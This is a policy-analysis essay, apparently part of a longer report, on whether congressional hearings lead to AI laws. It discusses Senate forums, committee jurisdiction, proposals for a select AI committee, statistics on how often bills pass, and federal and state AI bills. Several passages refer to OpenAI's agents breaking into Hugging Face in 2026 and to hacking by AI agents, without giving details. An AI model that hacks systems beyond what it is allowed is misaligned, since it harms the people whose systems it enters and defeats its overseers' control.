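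Hickok and Rotenberg are right about the record, since the hosts' roadmap links to written statements from the second forum onward but to none from the first, where the most powerful guests spoke. They are only half right that the senators said little about guardrails. The roadmap contains many recommendations about risk, but in most of them the senators only ask a committee to consider something.

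Their further claim, that secrecy helped cause AI bills to fail in that Congress, is weak. They argue that without public hearings, people did not understand the proposals or the need to act. But Congress was holding public hearings on AI at the same time, and years of heavily reported hearings on social media also led to few laws. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

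### Quieter settings in 2026

Some meetings fall between a hearing and a closed forum, such as the roundtable that a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held with company executives and academics on April 16, 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account posted by Representative Dave Min's office, quotes the members by name. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might amount to "engineering our own destruction." Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits.

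Two weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a livestreamed panel with American and Chinese computer scientists. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* reports that he complained the Senate had held no serious discussion of the threat of human extinction. Schumer had devoted the eighth forum largely to that threat, but few people could have known what its guests said.

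Sanders himself chose a private format in September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He planned an hour-long briefing for senators of both parties on September 16. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the break-in. Stan noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Schumer's first forum had been weighted toward company leaders, so neither panel was balanced.

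The briefing evidently took place. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026), published three days later, describes a bipartisan Senate briefing, after which Tegmark said that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington. He also called for an "FDA for AI," a regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. Tegmark was judging his own audience, and because the briefing was private, there is no transcript to show whether senators were persuaded.

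On September 23, a week after the briefing's planned date, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Semafor had reported the week before the briefing that Sanders was about to introduce such a bill, so the timing doesn't show that the briefing led to it. The briefing may have been meant to win support for the bill.

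Committee staff also consult experts in private when they draft bills. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on an unpublished bill about catastrophic risks, which Ted Cruz was writing with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune. OpenAI was the most supportive of the Commerce Committee's talks, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Experts would have had this private route to influence the text of a law even if every Senate forum had been public.

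### Which committees handle AI now

No committee has general jurisdiction over AI. Several have held hearings on the part of it that touches their existing work.

| Committee | What it has recently discussed | Its claim to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce | Competition with China, a safety bill | Technology and interstate commerce |
| Senate Judiciary | Chatbots and children, lawsuits against developers | Courts and civil liability |
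| Senate Banking | Chip exports, borrowing to build data centers | Export controls and banks |
| House Science | Benefits for research | Federal research |
| House Judiciary | Whether federal law should override state AI laws | Courts and the legal system |
| House Education and Workforce | Training people to use AI | Schools and labor |
| House Homeland Security | AI and cybersecurity | Protection of critical infrastructure |

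A statement that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published for its June hearing shows how members connect AI to a committee's work. According to the statement, AI companies borrow from private credit funds, which borrow from banks, so a collapse in AI could hurt the banks. A member of that committee can therefore ask about data centers without claiming expertise in AI.

More committees will probably get involved after January 3, 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and gain subpoena power. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that lawmakers have promised, in categories that include AI companies, chips, data centers, surveillance and the industry's ties to the White House. On November 23, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging" investigation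 of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. These investigations would put corruption and cost on the agenda alongside the dangers of the technology.

### Proposals for a new committee

Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI in September 2026. He argued that Congress needs a dedicated institution to keep up with the technology (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). After the November elections the idea became part of the contest to lead the Senate's Democrats, in which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Schumer.

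Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates on November 19, asking them to consider a select committee with enough "power and resources" to keep pace with AI and complement the existing committees (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He did not say whether it should be able to write bills. He also wanted independent evaluation of AI systems and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors by themselves.

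Van Hollen replied with a different plan, described in Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026). He proposed a bipartisan joint committee of House and Senate members that would develop legislation and hear from a range of experts. He also wanted to strengthen oversight by the existing committees and revive the Office of Technology Assessment. Schumer's spokesperson said Schumer had been working for months with the Democrats who will chair committees in January. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set limits on AI quickly.

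A select committee has only the powers that its chamber gives it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence can write bills and send them to the full Senate. The House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, which heard from Jack Clark in 2025, can hold hearings and make recommendations but cannot send a bill to the House floor. The House's climate committee, which existed from 2019 to 2022, could not even issue its own subpoenas. A select committee that cannot send bills to the floor can still choose witnesses, publish reports and attract press coverage, but it depends on other committees to advance legislation.

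Creating a new committee may take Republican votes, because opponents in the Senate can filibuster the necessary resolution and ending a filibuster takes 60 votes. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold 56 seats at most. A joint committee would also need the House to agree, and most joint committees cannot write bills, though the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could.

Existing committees have reasons to object to either proposal. Their chairs would have to share witnesses, publicity and possibly bills with a new committee. They can also argue that it would spend months hiring staff and repeating their hearings, while the Commerce Committee already has a draft. Similar resistance limited the Senate's 2004 reorganization. After the 9/11 Commission recommended a single committee for homeland security, senators gave that role to the Governmental Affairs Committee but left airport security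 and the Coast Guard with Commerce. Hickenlooper and Van Hollen seem to have expected such objections, since both promised that existing committees would keep an important role.

### What the venue argument predicts

In Baumgartner and Jones's theory, the choice of venue affects who testifies and which frame prevails, so the theory predicts different results for each way of organizing Congress's work on AI.

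| Arrangement | What the theory predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing committees keep AI | Each committee discusses its own part of AI, and most bills are narrow | One frame comes to dominate all the committees, or they agree on a broad law |
| New committee that cannot write bills | More exploratory hearings, with more researchers among the witnesses; other committees hold more hearings to defend their claims | The new committee calls the same witnesses on the same subjects, and other committees ignore it |
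| New committee that controls AI bills | Fewer committees hold AI hearings, and one frame prevails | Other committees hold as many hearings as before, and their tone stays as mixed |

The theory does not predict which frame would prevail in a committee that controlled AI bills. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy promoted reactors because its members wanted more of them. The senators now asking for an AI committee are worried about the technology, but the party leaders would choose its members, and companies could concentrate their lobbying on one small group. The nuclear monopoly lasted about 30 years, so one two-year Congress may be too short to show whether a similar monopoly over AI has formed.

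If Senate hearings become more critical of AI after January, it will be hard to tell whether a new committee is the cause, because Democratic chairs will have replaced Republican ones and both parties will still be responding to the Hugging Face break-in. The House is also changing hands, so it offers a rough comparison if it does not create its own committee. If hearings in both chambers become more critical by the same amount, that will not support the venue argument. The proposals for a new committee also fit the opposite explanation, in which alarm about AI came first and the demand for a new venue followed.

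The full Senate must still pass any AI bill, whichever committee handles it, and a single senator can block a quick vote, as happened to the Kids Online Safety Act. Popli (2026) reports in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* that Van Hollen also wants to change Senate procedures so that bills opposed by powerful companies cannot stall indefinitely.

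## Whether hearings predict laws

Senators who want an AI committee expect its hearings to lead to laws. Hearings would predict laws if bills that get hearings passed more often than bills that don't, or if hearings on a subject tended to increase before a law on that subject passed. Neither pattern would prove that hearings cause laws, because a chair may hold hearings on bills that were going to pass anyway, and an accident may prompt both the hearings and the law.

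### How often bills pass

Nobody seems to have measured, over a long period, how often bills become law after a hearing. The closest figure is for bills that a committee reports, meaning it votes to send them to the full chamber. According to Brookings, a Washington research institute, an average of 56 percent of the bills reported by House committees since 1947 became law, compared with 5 percent of all bills introduced.

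A committee chair can schedule a hearing alone, but reporting a bill takes a majority of the committee. Many bills get a hearing but no vote, so the success rate of bills that get hearings is almost certainly well below 56 percent. Committees can also report bills without hearing any witnesses on them.

The rate also depends on what a committee handles. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Activity*, which covers 1973 to 2000, found that some committees reported a much larger share of their bills than others, probably because their jurisdictions differ. According to a University of Washington analysis of the 2011–12 Congress, 22 percent of the bills that went to the Senate's Governmental Affairs Committee became law, accounting for 60 of the 284 laws Congress passed. That committee handles bills to name post offices, which almost nobody opposes and which need no witnesses,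 so an average that includes them is a poor guide to the chances of a disputed bill on a new technology.

### Why a large gap can mean nothing

A difference in success rates is hard to interpret, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose members introduce 10,000 bills and committees hold hearings on 1,000 of them. If 10 percent of the bills with hearings become law and 2 percent of the others do, a bill with a hearing is five times as likely to pass, yet nine in ten bills with hearings still fail. Most of the new laws, 180 of 280, also come from bills that never had a hearing.

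Now suppose that party leaders support 560 of the 10,000 bills. Each of those has a 50% chance of passing, and the rest have no chance. Chairs hold hearings on 200 of the supported bills because they intend to advance them, and on 800 of the rest to draw attention to a problem.

| | Heard | Not heard |
|---|---|---|
| Bills that leaders back | 200, of which 100 pass | 360, of which 180 pass |
| All other bills | 800, of which none pass | 8,640, of which none pass |
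| Success rate | 10% | 2% |

The rates are the same as before, but in this version no hearing changed any bill's chances. A backed bill passes half the time whether or not a committee hears it, so the whole gap comes from which bills the chairs choose to hear.

Selection can also hide a real effect. A chair may skip hearings on bills that everyone supports and hold them on bills that need more support. Bills with hearings then start with worse chances than bills without them, so a simple comparison understates how useful hearings are. In Diermeier and Feddersen's model, a hearing can persuade the rest of the chamber even when the committee has already decided, which is one reason to expect some effect.

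A better test would compare bills that had similar chances beforehand. Members often reintroduce the same bill in successive Congresses, and a new chair may grant a hearing that the previous one refused. Researchers could compare what happened to the same text with and without a hearing. But a new chair often comes with a change of party control, which affects the bill's chances whether or not it gets a hearing.

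### Laws and hearings that do not match up

Researchers can calculate a success rate for heard bills only if they can match each hearing to a bill, and a nonreferral hearing has none. Sam Altman testified in May 2023 at a hearing with no bill under consideration, and Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill on testing AI systems more than two years later. A researcher could count that hearing as having led to the bill, count it as having led to nothing, or leave it out of the study.

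The two-year life of a Congress causes a similar problem. Bills that have not become law expire when a Congress ends, so a hearing in one Congress may need to be matched to a law passed in the next. Elliston Berry testified in June 2024, and the Take It Down Act became law eleven months later, in a new Congress. A count that stopped at the end of 2024 would include her hearing among those not followed by a law.

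Many ideas also become law inside other bills. Volden and Wiseman (2024) followed bills through three Congresses, from 2017 to early 2023, in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*. They used text analysis to find bills whose language turned up in another bill that passed, such as a spending package or the annual defense bill. In each Congress, about 550 bills sponsored by senators got past the committee stage, and the table shows what happened to them.

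| Outcome for senators' bills that got past committee | 2017–18 | 2019–20 | 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law on their own | 24% | 21% | 29% |
| Became law inside another bill | 7% | 10% | 18% |
| Passed the Senate but did not become law | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Died in the Senate | 49% | 44% | 37% |

Nearly two in five of the bills that became law in 2021–22 were enacted as part of another bill. A study that counted only bills signed under their own numbers would therefore understate how often bills become law, whether or not they had hearings.

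A bill that passes one chamber may also never get a hearing in the other. In each of the three Congresses, more than 700 House-passed bills reached the Senate, and more than half of them died in a Senate committee without a hearing. The share was highest, 61 percent, in 2019–20, when different parties controlled the two chambers. From January 2027 Democrats will control both chambers under a Republican president. None of the three Congresses had that combination, so these figures are only a rough guide to what will happen to AI bills.

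Large bills also contain provisions that no witness discussed. *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity* (Lewallen, Theriault and Jones, 2020) describes how Republicans moved the 2017 tax law through both chambers in five weeks. The Senate Finance Committee had held several hearings on tax reform in earlier years, but no committee held one on the bill itself, and senators were still writing changes in its margins on the floor. The law counts as having had a hearing only if hearings on the general subject are enough.

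A hearing on the actual bill may not help much either. Lewallen and colleagues' other example is a 2015 bill against human trafficking. The Senate Judiciary Committee heard from four senators and four advocates, who all supported the bill and did not discuss its details. Democrats discovered a restriction on abortion spending only when the bill was about to reach the floor. The Senate passed the bill 99 to 0, after a fight that also delayed the vote on a new attorney general. Any count would include this as a heard bill that became law, although the hearing had not covered the one provision that senators disagreed about.

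### Fewer hearings about solutions

Lewallen and colleagues coded 21,830 committee hearings held from 1971 through 2010, more than a third of all hearings in that period. They classified each one as being about a problem, how an existing policy was working, or a proposed solution, such as a bill or regulation. Solution hearings made up 44 percent of the total. The researchers also counted a hearing as exploratory if at least one witness differed from the others or if testimony gave analysis without taking sides. Sixty-nine percent of hearings met this test, but it is a generous one, since a single dissenter is enough.

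The share of hearings about solutions fell significantly over the forty years in 12 of the 19 subjects compared. It fell fastest, by about 4 percentage points per Congress, in science and technology, a category that includes space and telecommunications. Over the whole period, 31 percent of science and technology hearings were about solutions.

The size of that decline is uncertain, more so than its direction. A steady fall of 4 points per Congress would add up to 76 points over the period, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 31 percent, so the drop was probably steep at some times and slight at others. The sample has only 309 science and technology hearings, or about 15 per Congress, so a few hearings could change the percentage a lot.

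If committees spend more of their time on problems, the number of hearings predicts laws less well, because fewer of the hearings are close to a decision. Lewallen and colleagues also think the shift helps cause gridlock, since members who hear little about the details of proposals fall back on their party's position. Their earlier article, *Congressional dysfunction* (2016), reported that members were receiving one-sided information. The cause could also run the other way, because party leaders have taken over writing many major bills, which leaves committees with problems to discuss and fewer solutions to examine.

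Most of the prominent AI hearings since 2023 have been about problems or about competition with China. That makes them typical of science and technology hearings in recent decades, so their number is not a sign that Congress is close to legislating.

### Media storms and other common causes

When hearings on a subject increase and a law follows, the same event may have caused both. An oil spill, for example, can lead to hearings and to a law that might have passed without them. Researchers have closely studied how events lead to hearings, but they have not yet traced the full sequence from event to hearing to law across many subjects.

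In *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (2017), Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues compared 31,034 front-page stories in *The New York Times* with 15,435 congressional hearings from 1996 to 2006. They sorted both into the same 16 domestic subjects and measured how each subject's monthly share of hearings related to its average share of front-page stories over the previous three months, controlling for earlier hearings, public opinion and the time of year.

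The study looked especially at media storms, which are sudden, large surges of news coverage of one subject. To qualify, coverage had to rise by at least 150 percent in a week, take up at least a fifth of the front page and last at least a week. Of the 112 storms in the period, the study used the 61 that happened in the United States, including the Columbine school shooting and Hurricane Katrina.

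When a subject's share of the front page rose by 1 percentage point, its share of hearings rose by 0.26 points in ordinary times. The increase was 0.39 points if one of the previous three months had a media storm, and 0.53 if two did. Walgrave and colleagues conclude that Congress responds disproportionately once coverage passes a threshold. They suggest that politicians realize they have ignored a problem and then rush to avoid being the last to act on it.

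The model also subtracts 2.4 points from a subject's share of hearings for each storm month, which cancels out the stronger response to coverage during storms until the subject has averaged about 18 percent of the front page for three months. A typical subject averages about 3 percent, so only the largest storms go with more hearings than the same amount of steady coverage would. In separate analyses of storm periods and ordinary periods, the difference between them was on the edge of statistical significance. The model explains only about 5 percent of the month-to-month variation in a subject's share of hearings, so news coverage influences hearings but predicts them poorly.

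They also tested the direction of the effect and found that past coverage and past hearings each helped forecast the other, but coverage was the better forecaster. Public concern, measured by Gallup's question about the country's most important problem, had no detectable effect on the next month's hearings.

The study covers hearings but not laws. Walgrave and colleagues treat the press mostly as a carrier of news about real events, and their own examples show how one event can lead to both hearings and laws. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress held dozens of hearings and, in July 2002, passed a major law on corporate accounting. Congress also passed a law in the case of Terri Schiavo, a brain-damaged Florida woman whose husband wanted to remove her feeding tube. It did so within days in March 2005, too quickly for hearings to have done much to shape the law. In both cases,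 a scandal or court fight was front-page news before Congress responded.

Election promises may be another cause of both hearings and laws. Fagan (2017), in *Marching Orders*, compared the two parties' presidential election platforms with congressional hearings and recorded votes from 1948 to 2014. Subjects that the president's party had emphasized took up more of Congress's agenda in the two years after the election, and the effect then faded. The effect appeared mainly in hearings on bills under unified government and in recorded votes under divided government.

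Events often divert Congress from such promises. The parties published their 2008 platforms a few weeks before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and the next Congress spent much of its time on the financial crisis. Fagan's figures also show that hearings and votes correspond only loosely. Public lands accounted for 16.3 percent of hearings on bills but only 5.2 percent of recorded votes, probably because many such bills pass without a recorded vote. Science and technology accounted for 3.6 percent of nonreferral hearings, 3.0 percent of hearings on bills and 1.9 percent of recorded votes.

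### Five technologies compared

The table below gives the time from the first prominent hearing on how to control a technology to the first federal law that put binding rules on the people or companies using it. It covers nuclear power, genetic engineering, the early internet, social media and AI. The busiest years for hearings are rough estimates, except for nuclear power, where Baumgartner and Jones counted the hearings.

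| Technology | First prominent hearing | Busiest years for hearings | First binding federal law | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | October 1945 | 1970s | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 | 10 months |
| Genetic engineering | April 1975 | 1977 | None on laboratory research | No law after 51 years |
| Early internet | July 1995, on online pornography | 1995–99 | Communications Decency Act, February 1996 | Under 7 months |
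| Social media | April 2018 | 2021–24 | Law to force the sale of TikTok, April 2024 | 6 years |
| AI | May 2023 | Perhaps still to come | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | 2 years |

Some laws came within a few months of the first hearings, and some hearings were never followed by a law. The two shortest lags are poor evidence that hearings influence laws. Congress acted on atomic energy because of the bomb, and the busiest period of nuclear hearings came a quarter of a century after the law. The Senate voted for the Communications Decency Act before any committee had heard a witness on online pornography.

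Hearings on social media and AI came before the first laws, but those laws did not address what most of the witnesses had warned about. The TikTok law was about Chinese ownership, and the Take It Down Act covers almost nothing that Sam Altman, Gary Marcus and the other witnesses discussed in 2023.

Small changes in what counts as a first hearing or a law also change the lags a great deal. A House subcommittee questioned social networking companies about child safety in June 2006, and counting from then makes the social media lag almost 18 years. The AI lag becomes eight and a half years if it starts in November 2016, when Ted Cruz chaired a Senate hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" with a co-founder of OpenAI among the witnesses. On April 11, 2018, the day of Mark Zuckerberg's second appearance, President Trump signed a law making websites liable for promoting sex trafficking.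 If that counts as a social media law, the lag after Zuckerberg's testimony disappears. Congress also passed a law on labeling genetically engineered food in 2016, 41 years after Edward Kennedy's first hearing.

Five cases would be too few for a reliable rule even if the dates were undisputed. All five technologies also became famous controversies. A fair test would include technologies that drew a hearing or two and then dropped off the agenda, which would probably lower the share that led to a law.

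### What became of the AI bills

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on how companies build, test or release advanced AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes bills still in committee on subjects from copyright to kill switches. Apart from the Take It Down Act, the AI measures that had become law mostly gave instructions to federal agencies. One of these, a 2020 law to coordinate federal AI research, passed as part of the annual defense bill.

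| Proposal | What it would do | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Punish people who publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, and make platforms remove them | Became law in May 2025 |
| Moratorium on state AI laws | Stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years | Passed the House in May 2025; the Senate removed it in July |
| Bill on fake intimate images | Let victims sue | Passed the Senate in January 2026; the House had not taken it up by November |
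| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Set up an Energy Department program to test advanced AI | Sponsors asked for a floor vote in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Create broad federal rules for AI | Supporters sought a committee vote in September 2026 |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Require a "kill switch" that a person can activate | Pending in the House |
| Hawley–Murphy liability bill | Make AI companies and users answer for hacking by their agents | Announced in September 2026 |

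The moratorium on state AI laws came closest to changing AI policy on a large scale, and it had almost no hearing record of its own. House Republicans put it in their budget bill in May 2025, within a week of the "Winning the AI Race" hearing, where executives had complained about differing state rules. A House subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation the day before the House passed the bill. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters of overriding state laws later returned with a shorter version. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had drafted a bill to suspend state AI laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

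By the end of the summer Obernolte and Trahan were promoting a comprehensive bill, the FRONTIER Act. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing AI systems to the bill and hold a markup in September, where the committee would amend the bill and vote on it. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported this on August 24, more than a month before Josh Hawley's hearing on rogue agents.

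The break-in also revived Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, introduced in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department evaluate the risk of "adverse AI incidents," including loss of control and weaponization by foreign adversaries. On September 15, 2026, the two senators asked Senate leaders for a vote, writing that hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about what such systems could do. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) attributes the sudden interest in AI bills to the incidents and to warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act before the November elections, and he said Congress should not smother innovation.

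Hawley's liability proposal is the clearest example of a proposal that came before its hearing. He announced it on September 29, the day before the hearing, so the testimony cannot have given him the idea. The bill includes the liability rules he argued for at the hearing, and it would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to a company or user who deploys an AI agent to commit a crime. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on October 1 that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the bill, but Roll Call still described it as upcoming that day.

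The hearing may still help the bill. Paul Ohm's testimony on proving intent gives the sponsors a reason for the criminal provisions, and his call for strict liability gives critics of the bill a stronger alternative. But Hawley held the hearing in a homeland security subcommittee, and a bill on civil liability and criminal penalties would probably go to the Judiciary Committee. A count limited to hearings in the bill's own committee would then exclude this one.

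On the day Hawley announced his proposal, Trump and Johnson met AI executives at the White House, and the companies signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding." Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the next day that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments. The commitments could weaken the case for a law, as the drug companies' promises did in the 1970s, or strengthen it if a company publicly breaks them.

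Democrats added proposals of their own in October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on a single day, a House Democrat circulated a draft to make it easier to sue AI developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. All of these bills will expire when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. The defense bill was the only remaining way to enact such proposals in 2026. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the version that the House had passed by mid-October with the Senate's. The Senate version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, so the final text was still open to late additions.

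The delay has come despite public support for regulation. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the leaders who controlled the floor in 2025 and 2026 preferred to leave the industry mostly alone. Their successors in January will be more favorable to regulation but will need the signature of a president who has said he opposes it.

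### The state laws

Three states have passed the kind of AI law that Congress has only discussed. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for developers. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it also takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it the month it was signed as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

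California's law, SB 53, had the fullest hearing record, and its history shows how little a hearing alone predicts. In 2024 committees in both chambers heard SB 1047, a stricter bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He asked a group of academics for advice, and their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener had introduced SB 53 earlier that year as a narrower measure on whistleblowers and public computing power, and the Senate's committees heard it in that form. Wiener added the transparency rules in July, after the Senate had passed the bill, and Newsom signed it in September.

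California committees normally hear the bills that move through the legislature, so both SB 1047 and SB 53 had hearings, but only SB 53 became law. Its content was different, and the changes came mainly from a panel that the governor had appointed. Similarly, late in the recombinant DNA debate, scientists meeting outside Congress changed what members thought necessary. The SB 1047 hearings may still have mattered, because they showed Wiener which provisions drew the most opposition.

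In New York, committees usually vote on bills without taking testimony, and the RAISE Act appears to have become law without a public hearing of its own. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The bill's sponsors could still draw on two years of federal testimony and on the California debate. In Illinois, people can file a "witness slip" to support or oppose a bill without testifying. It is unclear how much testimony shaped SB 315.

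Party control and voting rules explain the three states' laws better than hearings do. In each state, Democrats held the governorship and both chambers, and a bill did not need 60 percent of the upper house to get a vote. Republicans also had unified control in Washington in 2025 and 2026, but their leaders did not want such a law. Congress held far more hearings on AI than the three legislatures needed to pass their laws.
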